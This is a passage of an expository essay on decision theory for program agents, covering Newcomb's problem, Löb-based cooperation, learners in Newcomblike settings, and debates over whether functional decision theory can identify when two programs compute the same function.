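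Soares and Fallenstein use a related design that goes through the possible payoffs from highest to lowest, looks for an action that provably leads to each payoff, and returns the first such action it finds. This works when the agent is reasoning about its own choice. If it proved that it would not take some action, and concluded from this that the action led to the best payoff, it would take that action, and its axioms would be inconsistent.

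The same method can fail when used to evaluate another program. Suppose a program always returns "Low" and earns 1, while "Medium" would have earned 2 and "High" 3. Because the program provably never returns "Medium", one can prove that it would earn 3 if it did. The method may therefore select "Medium" as the program's best choice. Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether it makes sense to ask what would happen if such a program chose differently, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it counts as an agent.

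Löb's theorem can also help programs cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. With the payoffs in Drescher's talk, mutual cooperation pays $99 each and mutual defection $1 each. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) lets the players be programs that read each other's source code, and describes this game as analogous to Newcomb's problem. Suppose each program cooperates if it can prove that the other will. If there were a proof that both cooperate, both would find it and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore exists, so both programs cooperate and get $99 each.

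### An agent that can trust its predictor

In the program U, the line that fills box B calls A, so the prediction cannot be wrong. A more realistic predictor is a separate program that reasons about A. The agent's choice then depends on what the two programs can prove about each other.

Either the agent or the predictor may have stronger axioms, and either may be able to search further for proofs. For example, ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is stronger than Peano arithmetic. ZFC implies that whatever Peano arithmetic proves about whole numbers is true, but Peano arithmetic does not imply the same about ZFC. *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles* works through two ways of dividing these strengths between them. It gives each program an oracle, but versions with ordinary searches are easier to follow.

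| | Agent | Predictor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trusts predictor | Stronger axioms, shorter search | Weaker axioms, longer search | Agent one-boxes and gets $1,000,000 |
| Agent simulates predictor | Weaker axioms, longer search | Stronger axioms, shorter search | Agent two-boxes and gets $1,000 |

Take the agent with the stronger axioms first. The predictor searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic about what the agent will do, and fills box B if she finds a proof that it will one-box. The agent searches for proofs in ZFC, up to some fixed length. It looks for an action that pays $1,001,000, then for one that pays $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and takes the first it finds. Its reasoning goes like this:

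1. Everything that Peano arithmetic proves about my output is true. So if the predictor finds a proof that I one-box, I one-box.
2. My search has a fixed length, so I will stop. Peano arithmetic can follow my computation line by line to the end. So if I one-box, there is a proof that I do, and the predictor will find it.
3. Box B is therefore full if I one-box and empty if I don't.
4. So if I one-box I get $1,000,000, and if I two-box I get $1,000.

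The agent will not find a proof that some action pays $1,001,000. If it did, it would take that action and receive one of the two amounts in step 4 instead, so its axioms would have proved something false. It then looks for a proof that some action pays $1,000,000, finds one for one-boxing, and one-boxes. The predictor has already followed the computation to the same result, so box B is full.

The agent knows only that the contents of the box match its choice. It never works out what they are, much as the agent in the original problem knows that the predictor is reliable without knowing what she predicted.

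### Agent simulates predictor

If the two programs' abilities are exchanged, the predictor has the stronger axioms but a limited search, and leaves box B empty if the search fails. The agent has only Peano arithmetic, but it can search long enough to follow the predictor's entire computation and prove whether the predictor filled box B.

If she has predicted one-boxing, the agent works through her computation and proves that box B is full. It can then prove that two-boxing pays $1,001,000, which is the first thing it looks for, so it takes both boxes. If she has predicted two-boxing or has reached no answer, the agent proves that box B is empty. No action then pays $1,001,000 or $1,000,000, but two-boxing pays $1,000, so the agent again takes both.

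This argument is short enough for the predictor to find. Her axioms imply that the agent's are consistent, so she can conclude that the agent will reason this way. She proves that it will two-box whatever she predicts, and leaves the box empty. The agent gets $1,000, whereas the one-line program `return 1`, which can't reason, would have received $1,000,000 from the same predictor.

Extra reasoning power hurts this agent because calculating the prediction is like looking into the box. Even if the box is closed, an agent that has proved what is in it faces the transparent Newcomb problem, and if it then takes whichever action pays more, it will take both boxes. Knowing the prediction would not hurt an agent that one-boxed anyway, because it would find the box full, provided the predictor could foresee that it would one-box.

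One could argue in the agent's defense that it has no reason to trust the predictor. To connect its choice with the contents of the box, it would have to prove that if she predicts one-boxing, it will one-box. It could do this if it knew that her axioms prove only truths, but Peano arithmetic cannot prove that about ZFC. In the original problem, by contrast, the agent knows the predictor's record. This defense is fair as far as it goes, but the agent would still do better if it knew less.

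Slepnev also described a game in which a more powerful reasoner loses to a weaker one, and Soares and Fallenstein retell it. A human and an agent that can simulate her perfectly each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise neither gets anything. The human has heard that the agent is a superb predictor, so she writes 9, trusting it to foresee this. The agent does, and writes 1 because $1 is better than nothing. It ends up with less because it can predict her number and has to treat it as fixed, while she can't predict the agent's number and so never has to respond to it.

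A natural remedy is to extend UDT so that the agent also chooses a policy, such as "one-box, whatever I work out about the prediction", before taking its own calculations into account. Demski and Garrabrant call this logical updatelessness and list it as an open problem. It is difficult because the agent must calculate something to compare policies, and it has to decide which of its results to ignore.

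A more modest remedy is for the agent to commit early. It could spend its first second deciding whether it would benefit from being predictable, before it begins the long calculation. Even a weak predictor may be able to follow that first second. If the agent played many rounds, it could learn from experience that box B is full when it one-boxes without a long calculation. But in a single game it would have to recognise the danger before it had worked out the prediction, and a plain search for proofs gives it no reason to stop early.

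### What reading the code cannot reveal

Nobody, including Newcomb's predictor, can predict every program by reading it. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide correctly, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. For any program Q, someone could submit "run Q, then one-box", which one-boxes if Q stops and otherwise never chooses. A predictor who was always right about such submissions would solve the halting problem.

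The rules could include a time limit. If a program that hasn't answered within an hour counts as two-boxing, the predictor can in principle follow the code for an hour's worth of steps and see whether it one-boxes. She needs enough computing power to do this, but not an oracle. She may also be able to skip most of the steps. For example, she can tell what `return 1` does without running it.

A time limit doesn't remove the problem of programs that deliberately defy prediction. Suppose the agent has a copy of the predictor's code:

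```
def A():
    if predict(A) == 1:
        return 2
    else:
        return 1
```

This program does the opposite of whatever the predictor says it will do. If the predictor runs the program to find out what it will do, the program runs the predictor, and neither finishes. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy compares this to the self-referential paradoxes of logic. Nobody can tell you what you will do if you might listen and then do something else. Kosoy adds that an agent runs into a similar limit with itself. It has to work with all of its hypotheses about the world, so each must be simpler than the agent, and none can contain a complete description of it.

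Whether the contrarian succeeds depends on who has more time to compute. For any computable limit on running time, there is a predictor that learns to predict every evasive program that stays within the limit, and an evasive program that learns to evade every predictor that stays within it. Contrarians that have to run the predictor's code first cannot evade her if she is much faster than the programs she reads.

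Defying the predictor also earns less money. If she can't determine what the contrarian will do and leaves box B empty when in doubt, the contrarian takes only the empty box. This refutes her prediction but earns nothing, whereas `return 2` would have taken both boxes and earned $1,000.

Drescher mentions this problem when explaining why box B is opaque in the standard version. If the agent can't learn the prediction, the predictor doesn't have to account for the agent's reaction to it, and so doesn't have to predict her own output. Closing the lid hides the prediction from a human agent, but not from a program that has the predictor's source code and enough time to calculate what she put in the box.

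Slepnev's agent is slightly contrarian too, since it would take any action if there were a proof from its own axioms that it would not take it. But only proofs from its own axioms have this effect, so a predictor with stronger axioms can prove that the agent one-boxes, just as we can.

### Agents that learn from rewards

All these agents know the rules from the start. Many artificial agents instead learn by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. A common kind of learner estimates how much reward each action brings, updates the estimates as it goes, and increasingly picks the action with the highest estimate. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) proved what can happen to such learners when their rewards depend on their policy as well as their actions.

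Self-driving cars are the motivating example. In an experiment where a car drives cautiously on randomly chosen days, it will have fewer accidents on those days. But if everyone knows that this type of car is always cautious, other drivers will cut in front of it, and caution will slow it down more than it did in the experiment.

Their version of Newcomb's problem uses small payoffs, with 5 in box A and either 10 or nothing in box B. The learner one-boxes with some probability p. The predictor knows p but can't foresee the individual random choice, so she fills box B with probability p. One-boxing then brings 10p on average, and two-boxing brings 10p + 5. The average for the policy as a whole is:

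p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

| Probability of one-boxing | Average when it one-boxes | Average when it two-boxes | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 10% | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |

Always one-boxing is the best policy, and it earns 10. But at every value of p, the learner's records show that two-boxing has earned 5 more than one-boxing. The learner therefore two-boxes more often, the predictor fills the box less often, and the learner's income falls towards 5. The learner reaches the conclusion of the dominance argument through experience, without any beliefs about causes.

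Bell and colleagues prove a theorem about learners whose estimates become accurate and that come to choose only the actions with the highest estimates. If such a learner's policy settles, it must settle on a "ratifiable" one, meaning that every action the policy takes has the highest expected reward given that the agent follows that policy. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is always to two-box. One-boxing is not ratifiable because an agent that always one-boxes would get 15 instead of 10 if it two-boxed once.

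A learner can escape this result if it stops experimenting. Without occasionally trying two-boxing, it may never find out that two-boxing pays more, and so it can keep one-boxing indefinitely. In this game, it then earns 5 more per round than it would if it had found out.

The result also depends on what the predictor predicts. If she forecasts the action itself with a fixed accuracy, and the learner can't randomise in a way she can't foresee, the reward depends only on the action. This is an ordinary learning problem, and a learner that tries both actions will find that one-boxing pays more. Bell and colleagues consider their version more realistic for AI, because someone who has read a program's code may know how likely it is to take each action without being able to foresee its pseudo-random choices.

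Some learners never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, the agent has to choose between two cities and dies if Death has predicted its choice. The only ratifiable policy is to pick each city half the time. A learner that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate can't follow this policy, so it keeps switching between the cities. Bell and colleagues proved that another common type of learner, which mixes its actions more smoothly, fails to settle in a specially constructed game with three actions. They suspect that it also fails to settle in a version of rock-paper-scissors where the penalty for losing is ten times the reward for winning. In their simulations of that game, the learners kept cycling among the moves.

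These theorems cover only learners that attach values to actions. Bell and colleagues point to earlier work on learners that attach values to whole policies. Those learners usually converge on the policy with the best results. Bell and colleagues also suggest training an agent to predict its reward as a function of its policy, but warn that nobody yet knows how practical this would be.

Aryal, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built an agent that scores whole policies. It uses infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Kosoy helped develop for agents whose hypotheses can't include a full description of the world. Where such an agent can't assign probabilities, it assumes the worst case. In their Newcomb's problem, box A holds $1 and box B holds $10 or nothing. A predictor with accuracy α reads the probability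 p that the agent will one-box, and fills box B with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The policy's expected value is:

10 × [p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p)

Increasing the probability of one-boxing, p, changes the agent's expected payoff by 10(2α − 1) − 1 times the increase, where α is the predictor's accuracy. This multiplier is positive when α is above 0.55. In simulations, the agent one-boxed above that accuracy and two-boxed below it. Neal calculated the same threshold for prizes in the ratio of ten to one.

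The experiment confirms that comparing policies leads to one-boxing, but it doesn't show that an agent can learn to do this, because Aryal and colleagues gave their agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance. The worst-case assumption was unnecessary, since an agent with this information could have compared the policies by ordinary expected value.

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics? (2024)* tries to make the best policy ratifiable by changing the agent's beliefs instead of its decision theory. A CDT agent that thinks it might be the predictor's simulation of itself has a causal reason to care what the simulation does. But whether this makes the best policy ratifiable depends on what the agent believes about the simulation. In one example with two boxes and the option of taking neither, the best policy is still not ratifiable if the agent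 assumes that the simulation's policy affects the prediction through the predictor's actual rule. To make it ratifiable, the agent has to assume a suitably modified rule instead.

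## Whether agent and predictor run the same function in different languages

An FDT agent takes one box because she thinks the predictor has computed the same function she is computing. That belief is easy to accept if the predictor ran a copy of the agent's code. But the predictor could instead have written a model of the agent in another programming language, and the two programs' source code might have almost nothing in common.

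Yudkowsky and Soares think the predictor needs only an accurate representation of the agent's decision function, not a copy, and that an imperfect representation weakens the dependence without ending it. But they admit that, while Pearl showed how to discover causes from observation, nobody has done the same for these dependences. They call this "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT.

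### Text, behaviour and relabelling

Suppose the agent is a Python program. It receives the predictor's accuracy as a whole-number percentage, compares the two expected values, and returns 1 for one-boxing or 2 for two-boxing:

```
def agent(percent):
    one_box = percent * 10000
    two_box = (100 - percent) * 10000 + 1000
    return 1 if one_box > two_box else 2
```

The predictor has written her model in JavaScript. It returns the boxes she should expect the agent to take, which are "B" if the percentage is above 50 and "AB" otherwise:

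```
function model(percent) {
  return percent > 50 ? "B" : "AB";
}
```

These programs have different text and, strictly speaking, different input-output behaviour, because for an input of 99 the agent returns 1 and the model returns "B". But if we translate 1 as "B" and 2 as "AB", they agree on all 101 possible inputs. The predictor needs only this agreement, since she knows what her model's answers mean.

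The programs still work differently. The agent calculates and compares two sums, while the model uses a threshold that the predictor worked out beforehand. In mathematics, a function is a pairing of inputs with outputs, whereas an algorithm is a procedure for computing the outputs from the inputs. Yudkowsky and Soares define subjunctive dependence in terms of functions, and they allow their two calculators to differ in design. But people on both sides of the debate often ask whether the agent and the predictor run the same algorithm, which is a much harder question.

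In *When are two algorithms the same?*, Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue that the title question has no general answer. Euclid found the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeated subtraction, while modern textbooks usually use division. Most mathematicians call both versions the Euclidean algorithm, although a child who can't yet divide could follow only the subtraction version.

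Small changes can also add up. The sorting method quicksort picks one item as a pivot and divides the rest into those above and below it. Some versions use the median of three items as the pivot. Using five items instead of three hardly seems to make a new algorithm, and neither does using seven instead of five. But if we continue until the pivot is the median of the whole list, finding it is practically as hard as sorting the list. Blass and colleagues conclude that whether two algorithms are the same depends on why we want to know.

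Yanofsky's *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* also calls the question subjective. Precise definitions exist for narrow classes of programs. *On algorithmic equivalence of instruction sequences for computing bit string functions* (2014) gives one for programs that turn strings of bits of one fixed length into strings of another. The Python agent's task would fit, with seven bits for the percentage and one for the choice. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025), which shares its title with Blass and colleagues' paper, proposes a distance between programs based on chains of transformations that preserve what a program computes. But this distance applies only to programs that compute the same function, so it can't measure how close a predictor's model is to the agent if the model sometimes predicts the wrong choice.

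FDT avoids most of these difficulties if it requires only that the agent and predictor compute the same function. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, another defence of FDT, the agent imagines every instance of her function changing together, even if the instances work differently.

This standard can be too easy to meet. In any one decision the agent receives only one input. If that input is 99 and no other counts, a program that always returns "B" matches the agent, and so does a slip of paper with "B" written on it, even though the slip doesn't depend on what the agent decides. The two systems must therefore match over a range of inputs, but the definition doesn't specify how wide. The agent may also be unable to find out whether they match. That takes only 101 checks here, but as Yanofsky notes, no general method can determine, for every pair of programs, whether they compute the same function.

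### The foreign calculator

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill denies that there is any fact about whether two physical systems run the same algorithm. A foreign calculator might be exactly like ours, except that it shows a minus sign where ours shows none and no sign where ours shows a minus. If we enter 6288 + 1048, ours displays 7336 and the foreign one displays −7336.

If the minus sign means the same there as it does here, the foreign calculator is adding the numbers and reversing the sign of the answer, which is a different algorithm. But people in that country may write positive numbers with a minus sign, in which case the two calculators are doing the same sum in different notation. MacAskill thinks nothing about the calculators themselves could show which description is right. If so, whether the predictor has run the agent's algorithm also depends on how we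 choose to interpret her model, and FDT would recommend one-boxing on one interpretation and two-boxing on another.

The reversed sign matters less in Newcomb's problem than this suggests, because the predictor acts on her model's output. Suppose her model displays "AB" when the agent would take only box B, and "B" when the agent would take both. The predictor knows this, so she fills box B when she sees "AB". We can describe her model as predicting correctly in an odd notation, or as making reversed predictions that she then corrects. Either way, box B is full if the agent one-boxes and empty if the agent two-boxes, and the agent only needs to know what is in the box.

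This doesn't answer MacAskill's other point, that the same physical system can run many algorithms at once. On most accounts, a system performs a computation if we can map its physical states onto the computation's steps, and there may be many such mappings. Some process in the US economy might happen to match the agent's decision function. FDT would then require her to imagine the economy changing along with her choice, though that change is clearly irrelevant to whether she should take one box.

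A stricter account of computation would make such coincidences much less likely. A reader replying to Bentham's Bulldog's 2026 essay recommended the philosopher David Chalmers's account, which requires a system's parts to correspond to the parts of the computation and to interact in the right way. The reader argued that, by this standard, the economy would have to contain something close to a full simulation of the agent's brain, and accepted that the agent's choice would then make a slight difference to the economy. Since nobody has any reason to think the economy contains such a simulation, this seems a minor problem for FDT.

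### What would the other function output?

Suppose the agent and the model compute different functions that usually give matching answers. An FDT agent needs to know what the model's function would output if hers gave a different output. Bentham's Bulldog argues that there is no fact about this, because both outputs are mathematically necessary and the question is how one mathematical truth would change if another did. The same problem arises if we ask whether your brother, or an almost exact copy of you, would choose differently if your decision algorithm had a different output. Few predictors run an exact simulation of anyone, so Bentham's Bulldog concludes that FDT gives no recommendation even in the standard Newcomb's problem.

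Schwarz raises a related worry about probability in *On Functional Decision Theory*, besides the contradictions that follow from supposing something impossible. An agent who supposes that her function gives an output other than its real one presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic. But some of the facts she is certain of entail the real output. So she assigns probability 1 to those facts and probability 0 to something they entail, which breaks the rules of probability that expected values rely on.

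It is also unclear how much else the agent should imagine changing. If 6288 + 1048 were 7337, would 6288 + 1049 be 7338, or would it still be 7337? Similarly, if FDT recommended two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, would it still recommend paying the driver who rescues Parfit's hitchhiker? If that advice would change too, Schwarz points out, FDT could recommend an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another. MacAskill goes further and suggests that the laws of nature depend on mathematics, so a world in which one sum came out differently might have no atoms and nothing of value.

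The obvious remedy is to use ordinary probabilities and ask how likely the model is to output "two-box" given that the agent's function does. Bentham's Bulldog replies that this turns FDT into an updateless version of EDT, which would tell the agent not to smoke in the smoking lesion problem. Counting only correlations with other algorithms doesn't help. An algorithm could check whether people have the lesion and, if they do, damage their health and make them more likely to smoke. The agent's choice would then be correlated with an algorithm's output, but she would still have no reason to give up smoking.

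In a comment on MacAskill's critique, Demski accepts that the problem would be damning if another decision theory could avoid it, but thinks none can. CDT also needs someone to supply a graph of what causes what. A robot that repeatedly plays against an exact simulation of itself may find it easier to infer that it controls the simulation than that the two run on separate computers. Demski also argues that logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to unsettled mathematical claims, answers much of the worry about probabilities. But so far it has produced only conditionals that are closer in spirit to EDT, which is where Bentham's Bulldog expected the remedy to lead.

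Schwarz denies that CDT has the same problem. A causal decision theorist who considers one-boxing imagines a world where her decision function outputs "one-box", which is possible. This is easier to accept when the agent is a human being, who might have been a different sort of person, than when it is a program with fixed code. Another 2026 defence of FDT, *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, answers Bentham's Bulldog on other points but leaves this one to people who know the research better.

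### A proof in C and c

Another of Bentham's Bulldog's readers offered a way for an agent to connect its choice with another program's without imagining an impossible world. The agent is playing the Prisoner's Dilemma against its twin. It is written in the programming language C and sits in a red room. The twin is the same program translated into "c", an invented language that is just like C except that capital and small letters have exchanged meanings. The twin sits in a blue room. The two texts differ in every letter, but the agent can reason as follows:

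1. Suppose I cooperate in my situation, in a red room with a twin in a blue one. Then there is a step-by-step record of my program's computation that ends in "cooperate".
2. If I exchange "red" and "blue" throughout this record, it is still a correct record of my program. So my program would also cooperate in a blue room with a twin in a red one.
3. Translating a program from C into c never changes what it does. So the translated program also cooperates in a blue room with a twin in a red one.
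4. That is my twin's situation. So if I cooperate, my twin cooperates.
5. By the same reasoning, if I defect, my twin defects.

With the payoffs used earlier, the agent gets $99 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, so it cooperates. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's model takes the place of the twin. If the model is an exact translation of the agent, the agent can prove that box B is full if it one-boxes and empty if it two-boxes.

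The agent hasn't yet worked out what it will do, so it can suppose either choice and use ordinary logic to see what follows. It doesn't need to know how mathematics would differ if its function had another output. Slepnev's agent used the same method, and this one needs a similar safeguard against misleading proofs.

The second step works only if the program treats the two colours alike. If its code made it cooperate in red rooms and defect in blue ones, swapping the colours would produce a record of a computation that the program never performs, so the agent must check its code before relying on the proof.

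Reading the code also helps with a puzzle that Bentham's Bulldog describes. Someone has been psychologically identical to you up to the start of a Prisoner's Dilemma, and then defects. Apparently you should defect too. But if you defect, you are both running the same algorithm, so you should cooperate. If you cooperate, you are running different algorithms, so you should defect. The agent written in C avoids this circle because it establishes that the programs match before working out what either will do. If they match and the other program defects, the agent will defect too. Human beings have no code we can read, so their choices may be our only evidence of whether they were running the same algorithm.

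### Armstrong's mapping

Also in 2026, the researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a version of FDT that doesn't need a definition of "the same algorithm". The agent looks for a usable mapping between its own input-output behaviour and that of another system. Let f be the agent's function and g the other system's. Let φ be a reversible relabelling that turns inputs of f into inputs of g, and outputs of f into outputs of g. The two functions are equivalent if, for every input x that the mapping covers:

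g(φ(x)) = φ(f(x))

The equation means that relabelling the input and then applying g gives the same result as applying f and then relabelling the output. For the Python agent and the JavaScript model, φ leaves the percentages unchanged and turns 1 into "B" and 2 into "AB". With an input of 99, both sides of the equation are "B". For MacAskill's calculators, φ leaves the sums unchanged and reverses the sign of the answers, so the calculators are equivalent whatever the minus sign means in the foreign country.

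Armstrong relaxes this definition in two ways. Several inputs or outputs can share a label, so every way of picking up both boxes counts as two-boxing. The mapping can also leave out some inputs and outputs. It doesn't matter if one calculator has a key that the other lacks, or if nothing on the second corresponds to someone jumping up and down on the first.

The mapping also has to be exploitable, meaning the agent can gain by acting on it. The agent starts from what CDT would recommend and checks whether any mapping it has good reason to believe in would let it do better. If it finds none, it follows CDT. This requirement excludes the US economy, because nobody has found a mapping between an agent's brain and the economy that the agent could use. Armstrong accepts the implication that two agents in the same situation can be right to choose differently if one finds a mapping that the other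 misses.

Much depends on what counts as a good reason to believe in a mapping. A mapping that covers only the input 99 and turns 1 into "B" satisfies the equation for the slip of paper, but Armstrong would reject it because nothing suggests that the writing on the slip would change with the agent's decision. In simple cases the agent can check this formally, and in others it has to judge as people do with everyday evidence.

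But Bentham's Bulldog asked defenders of FDT to explain this very point, whether something would change with the agent's decision. Armstrong's proposal gives an agent a sensible procedure, and in clear cases it will reach the answer FDT's defenders want. It won't satisfy a critic who thinks there is no fact for the evidence to be about.

### From exact copies to proofs

Early programs for cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma required identical code, while later ones require only a proof. Howard and McAfee each described a program that reads its opponent's source code, cooperates if the code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Moshe Tennenholtz later obtained the same result while studying what he called program equilibrium, in which neither player could do better by submitting a different program. If your opponent submits this program, you can get $99 by submitting it too, but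 no more than $1 by submitting any other program.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* calls this program CliqueBot. It cannot be exploited, but renaming one variable in either of two cooperating copies makes them defect against each other. A programmer could give it a list of other programs to cooperate with, but would have to decide in advance which ones belong. Two programs also can't simply run each other's code, since neither would finish.

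FairBot, described earlier, is the program that cooperates if it can prove in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will. Two FairBots cooperate by an argument from Löb's theorem. The argument uses only what each program does if it finds a proof, so they don't have to be copies and can be written in different languages. They can also cooperate when they search for proofs in different formal systems, provided that both systems can prove everything that some suitable shared system proves.

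Programs can cooperate without computing the same function. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, even though FairBot would score higher by defecting. PrudentBot avoids this by also requiring a proof, in a slightly stronger system, that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects before it cooperates.

| | Against an exact copy | Against a version in another language | Against CooperateBot |
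|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |

FairBot and PrudentBot respond differently to CooperateBot, so they compute different functions. Yet they cooperate with each other, because each can prove that the other will. This undermines the claim that FDT can recommend one-boxing only if the predictor runs an exact simulation. A predictor could work like FairBot, filling box B if she can prove that the agent will one-box, and her program wouldn't have to resemble the agent's. But she would need the agent's code and enough time to find the proof, and the agent would need to know enough about her program to prove that its choice and her prediction match.

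### A predictor who only approximates the agent

Most predictors will have neither an exact translation nor a proof. If the predictor sets the threshold in her JavaScript model at 60 instead of 50, the model mispredicts the Python agent's choice at every percentage from 51 to 60 and predicts it correctly at the other 91. Relabelling the inputs and outputs cannot make the two programs match throughout, because the agent one-boxes at 50 percentages and the model returns "B" at only 40.

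If the input is 99, the model still correctly predicts one-boxing, but we cannot tell from the two programs whether its prediction would also have been correct if the agent's function had returned "two-box" for that input. Armstrong's mapping could leave out the ten percentages where the programs disagree, but we would still need some reason to think that the prediction would have changed. The way the predictor chose her threshold might provide one. If she estimated it by watching the agent make similar choices, an agent that chose differently would probably have led her to a different threshold, but there is no such connection if she guessed it.

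The case is much easier if the predictor has an exact translation but a faulty computer. Suppose her computer gives the wrong answer one time in 100, whatever the program outputs. If the agent's function had returned "two-box", she would have had a 99% chance of predicting that, so the usual expected values of $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing are correct.

A record of 99% accuracy does not tell the agent which kind of predictor she is facing. Suppose she thinks there is a probability d that the prediction would match her function's output whatever that output was. Otherwise, the prediction doesn't depend on her function, and box B is full with probability p. Then:

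Value of one-boxing = [d + (1 − d) × p] × $1,000,000

Value of two-boxing = (1 − d) × p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

One-boxing is better by d × $1,000,000 − $1,000. Two sets of numbers show how much depends on d:

| | Chance that a one-boxer finds box B full | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0.98, p = 0.5 | 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| d = 0, p = 0.99 | 99% | $990,000 | $991,000 |

An agent who always one-boxed would see a full box 99% of the time in either case, but FDT recommends one-boxing in the first and two-boxing in the second.

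The calculation is encouraging for FDT in one way, because one-boxing is better whenever d is above 0.001. The agent needs only slightly more than a one in 1,000 chance that the predictor has captured her decision function, and a predictor who has studied her carefully would seem to meet that standard easily.

Bentham's Bulldog would presumably object that d isn't the probability of anything. If there is no fact about what an approximate model would have predicted had the agent's function been different, she has nothing to be uncertain about. This objection doesn't apply to exact translations or to programs like FairBot, because the proofs that the outputs match don't depend on such a fact. For a rough model of a human, defenders of FDT still have to explain what makes one value of d more accurate than another.

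## When the predictor follows a simple known rule or reads the agent's DNA

A predictor may not need a model of the agent's reasoning. Suppose she has a text file of the agent's DNA and a short program that reads it and outputs "one box" or "two boxes". She has written the program in Python, JavaScript and C, and the three versions always give the same output. That output was correct for 99% of past one-boxers and 99% of past two-boxers. She fills box B if the output is "one box".

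The programs could work in two very different ways. They might look up a genetic marker, a place where people's DNA differs, because earlier players with a G there usually took one box:

```
def predict(dna):
    return "one box" if dna[1234567] == "G" else "two boxes"
```

Or they might work out from the DNA what sort of brain the agent has, and how that brain would reason about the boxes:

```
def predict(dna):
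    brain = grow_brain(dna)
    return brain.choose("Newcomb's problem")
```

Nobody knows how to write `grow_brain`, but anyone with a DNA file could run the marker program today.

### What the programs' agreement shows

The agreement among the three versions of the program shows only that they compute the same function of the DNA. If the marker is misleading for a particular agent, all three will be wrong about her, and translating the program into a fourth language would add no evidence about what she will do. On FDT, the three versions would all change together, but that doesn't show whether they are connected to her decision, which is what an FDT agent needs to know.

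One way to tell is to change the problem. Suppose box A held $2,000,000, so that nobody had a reason to leave it. The agent's decision function takes the situation as its input, so she would now take both boxes. The brain program would predict this if it were given the new problem. The marker program would still output "one box" for everyone with a G, because it doesn't take the situation as an input.

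### What DNA leaves out

Identical twins have almost the same DNA, so a program that reads only DNA will normally make the same prediction for both. If one twin takes one box and the other takes two, that prediction is wrong for one of them. Such a program can therefore be right about 99% of twins only if at most 2% of pairs choose differently. If 20% of pairs chose differently, it could be right about at most 90% of twins.

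Twins can disagree because they have read different books, had different teachers or thought about the problem for different lengths of time. A marker program ignores these differences, but a brain program has to make assumptions about them, since a brain needs experience to develop. If `grow_brain` assumes an average upbringing, it models someone with the agent's genes who was raised by other people, much like a twin adopted at birth. Comparing the Python and C versions won't show whether that person would reason as the agent does, because that is a question about people.

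### The three verdicts

Suppose the agent knows which kind of program the predictor uses, but not what it predicted. The theories recommend:

| | Marker program | Brain program |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Two boxes | Two boxes |
| EDT | One box, unless she can already tell which marker she has | One box |
| FDT | Two boxes | One box |

CDT recommends two-boxing in both cases because her choice changes neither her DNA nor the contents of the box. On EDT, one-boxing has an expected value of $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000 in both cases, since all that matters is how strongly her choice indicates the program's prediction.

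Only FDT distinguishes between the programs. A different decision would not have given her a different marker, so if p is the probability that she has the one-boxing marker:

Value of one-boxing = p × $1,000,000

Value of two-boxing = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

If the brain program reproduces her reasoning 99% of the time, the prediction would usually have been different if her decision function had given a different output. Each option then has the same expected value as under EDT.

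An FDT agent who isn't sure which program she faces will usually take one box. Suppose she thinks there is only a one in 500 chance that it is the brain program. One-boxing raises the probability of a full box by 0.98 in that case and has no effect otherwise, so its expected gain is 0.002 × 0.98 × $1,000,000, or $1,960. This is more than the $1,000 she gives up by leaving box A.

All this assumes she can't find out the prediction. If she had the marker program and her own DNA file, she could run the program herself, and EDT would then recommend two-boxing as well.

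### The tickle defence

Even without the file, the agent may be able to guess her marker from whether she feels inclined to take one box or both. This is the tickle defence again, with that inclination in place of the desire for a cigarette (the "tickle").

The defence works against the marker program if the marker affects people's choices only by giving them an inclination. Suppose 1,000 of 2,000 people have the one-boxing marker. Of these, 990 feel drawn to one box and 10 to both. Among the other 1,000, the numbers are reversed. Everyone thinks the problem over, and 90% of them, whatever their marker, then follow their inclination.

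The people with the one-boxing marker then include 892 of the 1,000 one-boxers and only 108 of the 1,000 two-boxers. An EDT agent who knows nothing about her own inclination should take one box. But the calculation changes once she notices it:

| What she knows about her inclination | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $892,000 | $109,000 |
| She feels drawn to one box | $990,000 | $991,000 |
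| She feels drawn to both boxes | $10,000 | $11,000 |

Among people who feel drawn to one box, 99% have the one-boxing marker, both among those who then take one box and among those who take two. The agent's final choice therefore gives her no further evidence about the marker, so EDT recommends two-boxing whichever way she feels drawn.

The defence doesn't work against a good brain program, because the program follows her deliberation to its end. If she feels drawn to taking one box but talks herself out of it, the program will probably have predicted this. Her final choice is still evidence about the prediction, even if she knows exactly how she felt at the start.

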